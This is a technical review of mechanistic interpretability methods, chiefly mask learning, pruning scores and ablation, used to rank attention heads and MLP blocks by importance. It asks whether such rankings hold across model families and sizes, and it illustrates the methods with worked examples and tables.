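# Do masking-based importance rankings of attention and MLP components hold across model families and sizes?

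## What is ranked, and what it means for a ranking to hold

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and scores every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, each with several attention heads and one MLP block. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks compute their outputs, often want to know which of these parts matter for a given behaviour. One way to find out is to score every part and sort the parts by score, which gives an importance ranking for one model and one task. The scores can come from pruning parts away or from learning a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that scale or replace each part's output while the model's weights stay fixed.

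Read causally, such a ranking puts the head that contributes most to the behaviour at the top. Whether this reading is right in one model, and whether it carries over to another, depends on what the units are and what "importance" means.

### The parts of a transformer

For each token position the model keeps a vector, some hundreds of numbers long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the residual stream. It starts out as an encoding of the token itself, the embedding. Each attention head and each MLP block takes the current stream as input, computes a new vector and adds it to the stream. The stream does no processing of its own: as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, it is simply the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. In outline:

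```
embedding
  + outputs of the layer 1 heads   + output of the layer 1 MLP
  + outputs of the layer 2 heads   + output of the layer 2 MLP
  + ...
  = final stream  ->  unembedding  ->  one logit per token
```

The unembedding is a matrix that turns the final vector into logits, the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities. Since this step is linear, the logit of any token is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full sum. A normalisation step rescales the stream, but most analyses treat the scaling factor as a constant. Because the logit is a sum, a researcher can study one component at a time by changing its term, although the outputs of later layers also shift because they take the altered stream as input.

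An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it compares a query vector with the key vectors of that position and all earlier ones to get weights that add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors at those positions, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original width. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLP blocks often transform features and retrieve facts.

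A component is one attention head or one MLP block. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls this the most common level of detail for work on circuits (the subsets of a model that researchers claim carry out a behaviour), though other studies use single neurons or whole layers. A layer with C heads has C+1 components (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), so GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, has 12 × 13 = 156 components.

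### Heads that share keys and values

In multi-head attention, the original design, every head has its own query, key and value matrices. This slows text generation, because each new token requires loading the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens. To speed this up, *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) proposed grouped-query attention, which divides the query heads into groups. All the heads in a group share one key head and one value head (together, a key-value head).

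```
multi-head, 4 heads:               Q1-KV1   Q2-KV2   Q3-KV3   Q4-KV4
grouped-query, 4 heads, 2 groups:  Q1,Q2-KV1         Q3,Q4-KV2
```

The design is ordinary multi-head attention when each head has its own group, and multi-query attention when all heads share one group. Multi-query attention is an older and more drastic way to save memory.

Differences in attention design complicate the comparison of rankings across model families, which are sets of models that share a design and training recipe and differ mainly in size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) studies two families: Pythia, which uses multi-head attention, and Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. The largest Pythia model in the study, with 6.9 billion parameters, has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP, for a total of 1,056 components. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with 28 query heads and one MLP,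 for a total of 812. It has only 4 key-value heads per layer, each serving seven query heads. Disabling one query head removes one head's output, while disabling one key-value head disturbs seven, and Pythia has no close equivalent to the latter. A claim about "the most important head" in a grouped-query model therefore needs to specify whether the researcher disabled query heads or key-value heads.

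Components are still harder to define in some newer designs. Barez and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, which uses a different compressed form of attention and replaces the single MLP block with a mixture of experts, so even "one MLP block" no longer refers to an obvious unit.

### What a component does to the output

One example covers most of the concepts needed here. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification (IOI). In a typical prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once.

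Their main measure of performance is the logit difference: the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. In this example it is logit(Mary) − logit(John), which is positive when the model prefers Mary. Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. For a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour this measure over probability for two reasons. Components add to logits, so a contribution of +1 counts the same whatever the other components do, while its effect on a probability depends on the starting value. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of a component that raises both names equally, for example because the sentence calls for a name. The drawback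 is that the difference can grow because the wrong name's logit fell, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

To find out what one component contributes, researchers ablate it by replacing its output with something uninformative and running the rest of the model as usual. Three replacements are common, and they can be illustrated with a late head whose output at the last position of the prompt favours Mary.

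Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. This is the simplest method, but zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later components may depend on the head's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues built their reference set by keeping the sentence templates but filling them with three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer, and they averaged within each template. The average keeps what the prompts share, such as the fact that a name belongs in a given position, but loses what varies, such as which name it is.

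Counterfactual patching takes the replacement from a closely matched prompt with a different right answer. For the example, the researcher runs the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is John, stores the head's output and inserts it into the run on the original prompt. The head really produces the inserted vector, and the patch tests only the effect of the difference between the two prompts. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of the second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping the roles of the two names locates components that track who is the indirect object, whereas replacing all the names brings in every component that the task needs. The circuit experiments in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), replace the repeated name with a third name ("Bob gave..."),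 which leaves the prompt with no single right answer.

Researchers also insert real vectors from many substitute prompts, one at a time, and average their effects on the output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes this from mean ablation, which inserts a single average vector. The two methods can give different results in a nonlinear network.

The single-component effect is the resulting change in the task measure:

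effect of component c = logit difference of the intact model − logit difference with c ablated

If the intact model scores 3.6 and the model without a particular attention head scores 2.6, the effect of that head is 1.0. Measuring this effect for every component and sorting the results gives a causal ranking, which is the standard for checking a ranking by mask score. This standard applies only to a particular task, measure and kind of ablation. For example, zero, mean and counterfactual ablation can give the same head three different effects.

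Even with all of that fixed, there are two complications. The first is whether to rank components by signed effect or by absolute size. Wang and colleagues found two heads, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, that push against the right name, so patching their direct contribution to the output raises the logit difference. Ranking by signed effect puts such heads at the bottom, below components that do nothing, while ranking by absolute size puts them near the top.

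The other is redundancy. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over copying the right name only when the usual heads are ablated, so the effect of ablating a usual head understates what it normally does. Wang and colleagues could knock out any single MLP block after the first layer and the model still performed the task well, but it failed completely when they knocked out all of those blocks together. Ranking components by their individual effects would place each of these eleven blocks low, although the model cannot do the task without them as a group.

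### Two measures of agreement

Spearman correlation compares two complete orderings of the same items. It runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). With no ties, and with d the difference between an item's two ranks among n items, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1). For example:

Suppose mask scores rank four components in the order A, B, C, D, and measured effects rank them B, A, C, D. A and B are each off by one place, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

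Jaccard overlap compares two sets, usually the top few components of each ranking. It is the number of members the sets share divided by the number of distinct members they have between them. For example:

One ranking has A and B as its top two components, and the other has A and C. These top-two sets share one of three distinct components, so the overlap is 1/3.

Spearman correlation and Jaccard overlap can disagree sharply on the same data. In GPT-2 small, only a few heads have a large direct effect on the IOI answer, but Spearman correlation gives the order of the unimportant majority as much weight as the order at the top. Reversing the first five of 156 components and leaving the rest in place lowers the correlation only to about 0.9999. Jaccard overlap ignores the order of components below the cutoff, but its value depends heavily on the size of the sets. Two random choices of 10 components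 out of 156 have an overlap of about 0.03. For two random choices of 78, it is about 0.33, which would be far above chance for sets of 10. A reported overlap is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the sets and the overlap expected by chance.

### Three different questions

"Does the ranking hold across models?" can mean at least three things:

1. Inside one model, do the components with high mask scores also have large measured effects?
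2. Is that match equally good in every model?
3. Do corresponding components hold the same rank in different models?

The first two are about the method that produces the ranking. The last is about the models themselves, and it needs a correspondence, a rule for matching the components of one model to those of another. Position numbers do not provide one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so even two models with the same design and training data might use head 1 of layer 3 for different things.

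A method can be equally accurate in two models whose components have quite different ranks. For example, suppose each model has four components, and some rule has already matched them across the models as A to D.

| Component | Mask score, model 1 | Measured effect, model 1 | Mask score, model 2 | Measured effect, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
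| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Within each model, the mask scores rank the components in exactly the order of their measured effects, with a Spearman correlation of 1. But the order is reversed between the models, with a correlation of −1, and the two models share none of their top two components. Using model 1's ranking to choose the most important component in model 2 would select A, which is the least important there.

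Conversely, mask rankings can disagree even though the components have kept their ranks. Two models may have the same causal order, A to D, while the mask method recovers it in one and scrambles it in the other. Mask scores alone are not enough to tell this case from the one in the table, so comparing mask rankings between models requires measured effects in both.

The answer matters in practice because researchers do most of this work on small models with open weights and hope to apply it to larger ones. Elhage and colleagues studied models of at most two layers, hoping to find patterns that would also apply to bigger systems. Five years later, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still describes most circuit studies as work on small models such as GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) gives small-model findings a limited but important role in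 judging frontier models, on the grounds that a larger model should be able to do whatever a smaller one can. But two models can share an ability without sharing the components behind it. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) finds differences between architectures in models of about one billion parameters. It notes that if these differences persist at 70 billion parameters and beyond, a circuit from Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Mistral Large, and each frontier model would need its own analysis.

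## How masks and pruning scores produce a ranking

Most methods for ranking attention heads and MLP blocks came from attempts to make models smaller. For that purpose, a score only has to identify the parts a model can do without. Researchers later treated the same scores as measurements of what causes a behaviour. This is a stronger claim, and how far it holds depends on how the score is computed.

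### Head scores made for pruning

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig began by deleting heads one at a time from a trained English–French translation model. Deleting a head significantly changed translation quality for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads, and in half of those cases quality improved.

To delete many heads, they needed an order. They attached a multiplier ξ to each head's output, equal to 1 in the ordinary model, and scored the head by how steeply the loss L changes with that multiplier:

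I(h) = average over examples of |∂L/∂ξ(h)|

A single forward and backward pass gives this slope for every head at once, so the score takes very little compute. But it measures the effect of shrinking a head's output slightly, which may differ from the effect of removing the head. The absolute value also hides the direction, so a head that harms the task can score as high as one that helps. Michel and colleagues divided each score by the overall size of the scores in its layer, which raises the ranking of heads in layers where every score is low. With this ranking, they could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and about 40% in BERT, a 2018 text-classification model, without a noticeable drop in performance.

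In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues instead used training to select which heads to keep. They gave each of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model a gate and added a penalty for every open gate. Training closed 38 gates and lowered BLEU, the usual 100-point measure of translation quality, by 0.15 points. Because the model's weights kept training along with the gates, the remaining heads could take over work from the closed ones. The result therefore shows which heads are enough for a retrained model. Later methods built for interpretation freeze the weights so that the scores describe the original model.

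### Masking one head at a time

The most direct score for a head in a frozen model is its single-component effect. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (Sheth, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect for every head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct as the rise in average loss from masking that head.

The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each correct token. The examples are 384 to 768 reasoning problems from three benchmarks covering school mathematics, multi-step yes/no questions and science questions. Masking sets the head's output to zero just before the output matrix.

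Masking a head occasionally causes a very large loss on a few problems. To keep these losses from distorting the ranking, Sheth and colleagues split the problems into three or five groups, score the head on each group and take the median score. In their development runs, averaging the scores gave less stable rankings across random seeds and choices of problems, though they give no figures.

They never mask an MLP block. To prune the whole model, they convert the head scores into factors between 1 (the lowest-scoring head) and 10 (the highest), and multiply the size of each weight by its head's factor. MLP weights get the average factor of the heads in their layer. Their ranking of MLP blocks therefore depends on the assumption that a layer's MLP matters about as much as its heads do, whereas they rank the heads using interventions.

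Sheth and colleagues blame this assumption for a failure at heavy pruning, though they did not mask any MLP blocks to test that explanation. After they removed half the weights of the Llama model, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 6 to 428, compared with 56 under Wanda, a pruning method that uses no head scores. When they pruned Mistral the same way, its perplexity was 10.5, compared with 9.8 under Wanda. If they are right about the cause, the assumption did far more harm in Llama than in Mistral.

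Masking one component at a time is also slow. The Llama model has 32 × 32 = 1,024 heads, so ranking them on even 384 problems takes 393,216 forward passes. The method misses redundancy too, as with the later MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. Masking every combination of components would detect it, but n components have 2ⁿ combinations, which is too many to test in practice.

### Learning all the masks together

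Mask learning replaces this enumeration with gradient descent. A component's mask m sets how much of its own output remains:

m × (the component's own output) + (1 − m) × (the ablation value)

Training adjusts all the masks at once to minimise a single objective:

task loss with the masks applied + λ × (a penalty on open masks)

λ sets the penalty for keeping a component. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) interpret it as a threshold, so a component should stay if removing it from the current circuit would raise the loss by more than λ. A learned mask therefore reflects what a component adds to the others still in the circuit, whereas one-at-a-time masking measures what it adds to the full model.

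The difference matters most for redundant components. Suppose two heads both copy the right name and either is enough. One-at-a-time masking gives both a score near zero. Training under a penalty can mask one of them without hurting performance, but not both, so one ends up near the top of the ranking and the other near the bottom. Which one ranks higher may depend only on random variation in training.

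#### Counting open masks or adding them up

An L1 penalty adds up the mask values. A mask at 0.5 adds half as much to the penalty as a mask at 1, so training shrinks any mask whose component can operate at reduced strength. The final value then reflects both how much the task needs the component and how well the later layers tolerate a weaker version of it. Li and Janson warn that such masks tend to settle between 0 and 1.

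An L0 penalty counts the masks that are not zero. A mask at 0.5 costs the same as a mask at 1, so there is no gain from shrinking a component that stays. But a count changes in jumps, and gradient descent needs a slope. The usual way around this is the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma proposed in 2018 and Voita and colleagues used for their gates. It makes each mask random, in three steps:

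```
u = a random number between 0 and 1
s = sigmoid( ln(u / (1 - u)) / b  +  a )
m = 1.2 * s - 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1
```

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the component's score, a, while the temperature, b, stays fixed. Because of the stretching in the last step, m is exactly 0 when s is below 1/12 and exactly 1 when s is above 11/12.

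With b = 1 and a score of 0, the mask is exactly 0 in 8% of draws, exactly 1 in another 8%, and in between in the rest. With a score of 2, it is exactly 0 in 1% of draws and exactly 1 in 40%. The probability that the mask is above zero rises smoothly with the score a, and the sum of these probabilities over all components is the expected number of open masks. This sum has a slope everywhere, so it can serve as the penalty.

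#### From heads to connections

The same technique works on edges, the connections that carry one component's output to the input of a later one. Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) learns a hard concrete mask for each edge. The researcher chooses a target t for the share of edges to remove, instead of fixing λ. If s is the current share, the penalty is λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)², and training adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to push s towards t. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) applies the same method to whole components under the name Node Pruning.

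Li and Janson found that hard concrete training left many edges undecided even after 10,000 batches. Their alternative, uniform gradient sampling, keeps an estimate θ of the probability that an edge belongs in the circuit. For each training example, the edge's mask is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 with probability θ(1 − θ), and otherwise it is exactly 0 or 1. At θ = 0.8, the mask is random in 16% of cases, fully retains the edge in 72% and fully ablates it in 12%. Only the random values contribute to the update from the task loss.

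The method samples mask values between 0 and 1 because the average slope of the loss over that range equals the difference in loss between the two ends, which is the full effect of ablating the edge. Michel's score uses the slope at one end only. Sampling is still an approximation, because training measures each edge's effect while many other edges are partly removed at random. In GPT-2 small, the method found a circuit for indirect object identification with 385 of the model's 32,491 edges. This was 52% fewer edges than in the smallest comparable circuit from ACDC, an older algorithm that tests edges one after another.

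#### A selection is not yet an order

Penalty-based training is good at dividing components into kept and removed, but this division does not rank the components within each group. After uniform gradient sampling, nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A researcher can still sort components by their underlying parameters, but the order among those clearly kept may reflect how quickly each parameter moved during training as much as the size of the component's effect.

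Another option is to train masks at several penalty strengths and rank each component by the smallest circuit that includes it. This gives a consistent order only if the circuits are nested, so that everything in a small circuit also appears in the larger ones. Arora and colleagues checked this on twelve combinations of model and task. On average, the larger circuit contained 90% of the smaller one's components for Node Pruning and 97% for masks with an L1 penalty. Both methods gave almost perfect nesting for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, however, the figure for Node Pruning was only 80%, which leaves a fifth of the components in a typical small circuit without a clear rank.

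### Causal head gating: fitting the masks twice

A mask near 1 can mean that the task depends on the head, or that the head has no effect and its mask has stayed near its starting value. A sparsity penalty resolves this by pushing the masks of heads with no effect to 0, but the masks of harmful heads also end up at 0, so useless and harmful heads become hard to tell apart.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, separate these cases by fitting the masks, which they call gates, under opposite pressures. If G(h) is the gate on head h, the loss is

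loss = − Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ logit(G(h))

The first sum runs over the training examples, where x is the prompt and y the correct continuation. The second runs over the heads, with logit(G) = ln(G/(1 − G)), clipped so that the task term dominates. A positive λ pushes every gate towards 1, and a negative λ towards 0. The researchers first fit the gates with λ = 0, then continue from those fitted gates twice, once with a positive λ and once with a negative λ. They call the resulting gates G⁺ (pressure to keep) and G⁻ (pressure to remove).

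A head that helps the task keeps a high gate even under pressure to remove it. A head that harms the task keeps a low gate even under pressure to keep it. A head with no effect follows the pressure. Each head gets three scores, shown here with invented gate values:

| Head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitating: G⁻ | Interfering: 1 − G⁺ | Irrelevant: G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
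| B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

Head A facilitates the task, head B interferes with it and head C is irrelevant. Sorting by the facilitation score gives something close to an ordinary importance ranking, but it puts B and C together at the bottom. The interference score distinguishes B from C.

The method needs only text with a correct continuation, not matched pairs of prompts, so it can handle worked mathematical solutions for which nobody could write a neat counterfactual. It needs just one parameter per head and takes minutes to fit. However, closing a gate amounts to zero ablation and has the same problems, and the method has no gates for MLP blocks.

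Nam and colleagues tested the scores by ablation in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, syntax and commonsense questions. They applied the G⁺ gates, sorted the heads by one of the three scores, and went down the list setting one gate after another to 0. They compared the log-probability of the correct answer with its value when the same gates were set to 1. Removing facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, removing irrelevant heads left it about the same, and removing interfering heads raised it until none of those heads were left.

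This intervention supports the three roles, but it is weaker evidence for the order of heads within a role. The changes accumulate over the first 50 heads, so reordering the strongest facilitating heads among themselves would leave much the same downward curve. The test also uses the gated model that produced the scores, and a head's role can change when the gates are refitted.

A ranking of this kind also mixes heads that do different parts of a task. When a prompt gives ten pairs of opposites and asks for another, the model has to work out the task from the examples and find the right word, and heads that help with either step will score as facilitating. Nam and colleagues therefore trained one set of gates to preserve one version of a task and destroy another, by subtracting the second version's loss from the first's. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they trained gates on five tasks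 to preserve learning from examples and destroy instruction-following, then tested them on a sixth task, turning singular nouns into plurals. Accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. Gates trained for the reverse destroyed learning from examples, but accuracy with instructions also dropped to 21%. The two abilities share at least some heads on this task, and a head's rank depends on which ability the researcher is trying to preserve.

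### Matryoshka attribution: one order for every circuit size

Arora and colleagues' own method learns an order directly. It has no sparsity penalty. Instead, it trains a single set of scores to work for circuits of every size, and the name refers to nested Russian dolls. Every component starts with a score of 0, and each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a circuit size k at random, from 1 to one less than the number of components.
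2. Take a pair of matched prompts with different right answers.
3. Add the same number c to every score, choosing c so that the sigmoids of the shifted scores add up to k. These sigmoids are the masks.
4. Run the model on the first prompt, mixing each component's output with its value on the second prompt according to its mask.
5. Adjust the scores so that the model prefers the first prompt's answer more strongly.

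Take four components with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. For k = 2, the right shift is c = −0.5. The shifted scores are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and their sigmoids add up to 2. The other circuit sizes need different shifts:

| Component | Score | Mask at k = 1 (c ≈ −1.89) | Mask at k = 2 (c = −0.5) | Mask at k = 3 (c ≈ 0.89) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| B | 1 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
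| C | 0 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| D | −1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Ranking components by how open their masks are gives the same order at every circuit size, and each mask is at least as open in a larger circuit as in a smaller one. To get a circuit of exactly k components after training, the researcher keeps the k components with the highest scores and fully ablates the rest.

The update in step 5 also has a simple form:

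change in score ∝ m(1 − m) × (benefit of opening this mask − average benefit)

The benefit is how much the loss improves when the mask is opened slightly and all the other masks are held fixed. The factor m(1 − m) is largest for masks near 0.5. In the k = 2 column it is 0.235 for B and C and 0.15 for A and D, so training adjusts the scores of components near the cutoff most. The cutoff changes from step to step because k does.

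The update subtracts the average benefit, so the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Adding 5 to all four scores would leave the masks unchanged, because c would fall by 5. A score of 2 therefore does not indicate the same effect in two different models, and only the models' rankings can be compared.

The method also takes little compute. In Arora and colleagues' experiments on whole components, it used 500 backward passes per task, compared with 3,000 for a single run of Node Pruning and between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes for patching components one at a time. Training separate masks at many sparsity levels took about 50 times as much compute as the Matryoshka method, whose circuits also scored higher on the MIB benchmark.

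However, the method forces each smaller circuit to be contained in the larger ones, so this nesting is not a finding about the model. If the best circuit of 10 components is not part of the best circuit of 50, a single order cannot produce both. The way k is sampled affects which sizes the order favors. Sampling k uniformly gives most of the weight to large circuits. In Arora and colleagues' tests, sampling k evenly on a logarithmic scale improved the small circuits of MLP neurons but made the large ones somewhat worse.

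The choice of optimiser can also affect the ranking. Adam, the standard choice, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. In its usual configuration, the first step depends only on the direction of a component's effect, so a tiny consistent effect counts as much as a large one. This made little difference for heads and whole MLP blocks, but for individual MLP neurons, the usual configuration did no better than chance at recovering those that earlier causal experiments had identified. Changing one constant in Adam fixed the problem.

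### Choices that reorder the components

Even in one model, the same method can give different rankings depending on what replaces a component. Li and Janson used several kinds of ablation to measure the effects of all 156 heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. The Spearman correlation with the ranking from counterfactual patching was 0.59 for zero ablation and 0.83 for mean ablation.

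They explain the gap by distinguishing two kinds of damage. Ablation deletes the information a component carries, but the replacement can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, later layers may respond to a vector of zeros as if it were a strong signal for something else. Their own method, optimal ablation, uses the constant replacement that does the least harm, which keeps spoofing as low as a constant can. Its ranking correlated at 0.91 with the one from counterfactual patching. The two methods also gave similar effects for the median component, but the average effect was 0.0296 under counterfactual patching and only 0.0035 under optimal ablation. The difference must come from a minority of components with large counterfactual effects, which are the ones a ranking is supposed to find.

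Causal head gating and Sheth and colleagues' one-at-a-time masking both replace masked values with zeros, while the Matryoshka method normally patches in values from a matched prompt. If their rankings disagree, this difference in ablation values may be one reason, separate from other differences between the methods.

The choice of loss most affects the ranking of components that oppose the right answer, such as the two heads in GPT-2 small that make the right name less likely. If the masks are trained to favor the right answer, masking such a head helps, and the head drops to the bottom of the ranking. If they are trained to match the full model's predictions, masking the head makes the match worse, so it can rank high. Li and Janson prefer to match the full model, because a circuit selected for the right answer can outperform the model it is supposed to explain.

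Arora and colleagues' results fit this account. They trained Matryoshka scores with different losses and measured faithfulness, the share of the full model's logit difference that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Faithfulness, averaged over circuit sizes and ten tasks, was 1.67 for scores trained on the logit difference and 0.98 for scores trained to match the full model's predictions. A value above 1 means the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The choice of loss had little effect on how well small circuits kept the right answer ahead of the wrong one.

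The ranking also depends on whether training keeps the top components or removes them. The default version of the Matryoshka method keeps the top k and patches everything else, so a high rank means that a component helps sustain the behaviour. Arora and colleagues also trained scores by patching the top k and rewarding a switch to the other answer. If two heads are redundant, keeping one is enough to sustain the behaviour, so the first version can rank the other far lower. Patching only one changes little, so the second version should tend to rank them close together. Each version did better when tested the same way it was trained.

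The ranking also depends on which units have masks. If only attention heads are masked, the head scores measure importance with every MLP block fully active. If the masks are on edges between components, the researcher needs a rule for turning edge scores into component scores. Counting the remaining edges ranks a head with many weak connections above a head with one strong connection, while using the strongest edge score reverses that order.

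### Settings that change meaning with model size

Researchers comparing models usually try to hold these choices constant. However, several common settings have a different effect in a model with more components, even when their values are the same. The table shows these effects for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. MIB also counts the input embedding as a unit, which gives 157 units in GPT-2 small and 1,057 in Llama-3.1-8B.

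| Setting | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty saved by closing one mask, if the penalty is 6 × the average mask | 0.038 | 0.006 |
| Units kept when the target is to remove half | about 78 | about 528 |
| Matryoshka steps with a circuit of 10 units or fewer, uniform k | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| The same, with k drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale | about 46% | about 33% |
| Average factor for an MLP block if one head in its layer has factor 10 and the rest have 1 | 1.75 | 1.28 |
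| Edges, with separate query, key and value inputs for each head | 32,491 | about 1.6 million |

The first row concerns the L1 penalty that Arora and colleagues use for one of their baselines, which is 6 times the average mask. Closing one mask reduces this penalty almost seven times as much in GPT-2 small as in the Llama model, because GPT-2 small has fewer masks to average over. A component with an effect of 0.02 on the task loss would close in the small model and stay open in the large one. Penalizing the sum of the masks avoids this problem. But if a larger model spreads the same work over more heads, each head has a smaller effect, so a fixed penalty per head closes more of them. The scale of the task loss also matters. If one model's logit differences are twice as large, the same penalty is effectively half as strong.

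For the Matryoshka method, the problem is that the top of the ranking gets less training in the larger model. With 500 steps and uniform draws, about 32 steps in GPT-2 small involve circuits of at most 10 units, compared with only about 5 in the Llama model. This alone could make the order of the top ten noisier in the Llama model. Logarithmic draws reduce the imbalance considerably.

The row on MLP factors applies to Sheth and colleagues' shortcut. One critical head raises the average head score much more in a layer of 12 heads than in a layer of 32, so the same pattern of head scores gives the larger model's MLP blocks less protection from pruning.

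The number of edges grows faster than the number of components as models get larger. The Llama model has fewer than seven times as many components as GPT-2 small but about 49 times as many edges. Li and Janson's penalty also has a term that discourages edges at components that have few other edges in the circuit relative to the number they could have. Ten remaining edges are a smaller share of the possible edges in the larger model, so the penalty on each is heavier.

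The edge count for Llama also depends on how the researcher treats grouped-query attention, since its 32 query heads per layer share 8 key-value heads. Counting separate key and value inputs for every query head, as in the table, creates separate masks for inputs that several query heads share. Causal head gating and one-at-a-time masking avoid this by acting on the output of each query head, but they don't score the shared key-value heads. Sheth and colleagues need such a score when they prune key and value weights. Their published formula is written for query heads that each have their own key and value weights, although the heads in both of their models share them. It therefore doesn't specify which query head's importance should protect a shared weight.

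## Testing a ranking against interventions in one model

A high mask score predicts that disabling the component will hurt performance on the task. Researchers can check this by comparing each component's score with the effect of disabling that component alone. More often, they intervene on all the top-ranked components at once. This takes only a few runs of the model, and the result includes any interactions among those components.

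### Removing the top components, or keeping only them

The necessity test ablates the top k components and leaves the rest of the model running. If these components matter, performance should fall sharply. The sufficiency test keeps the top k and ablates everything else, and performance should survive. Researchers usually report sufficiency as faithfulness. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, measure it against a fully ablated model:

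faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.6, the fully ablated model 0.1 and the circuit alone 2.9. Faithfulness is then (2.9 − 0.1)/(3.6 − 0.1) = 0.8. Completeness tests whether the circuit is necessary by applying the same formula to the rest of the model, with the circuit ablated. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

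Neither test measures the order of components within the set. Swapping the first and tenth components in the ranking leaves the same ten in the set, so both results stay the same. Repeating the tests at several values of k gives some information about the order, which is why benchmarks such as MIB average over circuit sizes.

A test of necessity also needs a baseline, because removing a large part of any model is likely to do damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives an example from OLMo-2-1B, a small open model with 272 components. In two late versions of the model, Li and Subramani ablated a circuit made up of the components that ranked in the top 30% on at least 95% of prompts. Accuracy on a multiple-choice task fell from 93–98% to 28–30%, but ablating a random set of the same size also lowered it, to 38–63%. With a top-10% cutoff, which gives a much smaller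 circuit, the random set did as much damage as the circuit.

The random set should also match the circuit in component type. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a random draw of 24 components contains fewer than three MLP blocks on average, while a top-ranked set of 24 may consist almost entirely of them. Nearly any ranking that puts MLP blocks first would look good compared with an unmatched draw, whether or not it selects the right blocks.

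### When two components can do the same job

In a hypothetical model with three components, A and B do the same job, which adds 1 to the task score whether one or both are present. C independently adds 0.3, so the intact model scores 1.3.

Ablating A or B alone changes nothing, as with the two redundant name-copying heads described earlier. Ablating C lowers performance by 0.3, so a ranking by single-component effects puts C first, even though ablating A and B together would lower it by 1.0.

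A sparse mask with a small penalty keeps C and either A or B, depending on the run. With a penalty between 0.3 and 1 per component, the penalty for keeping C exceeds its benefit, so the mask keeps only A or B.

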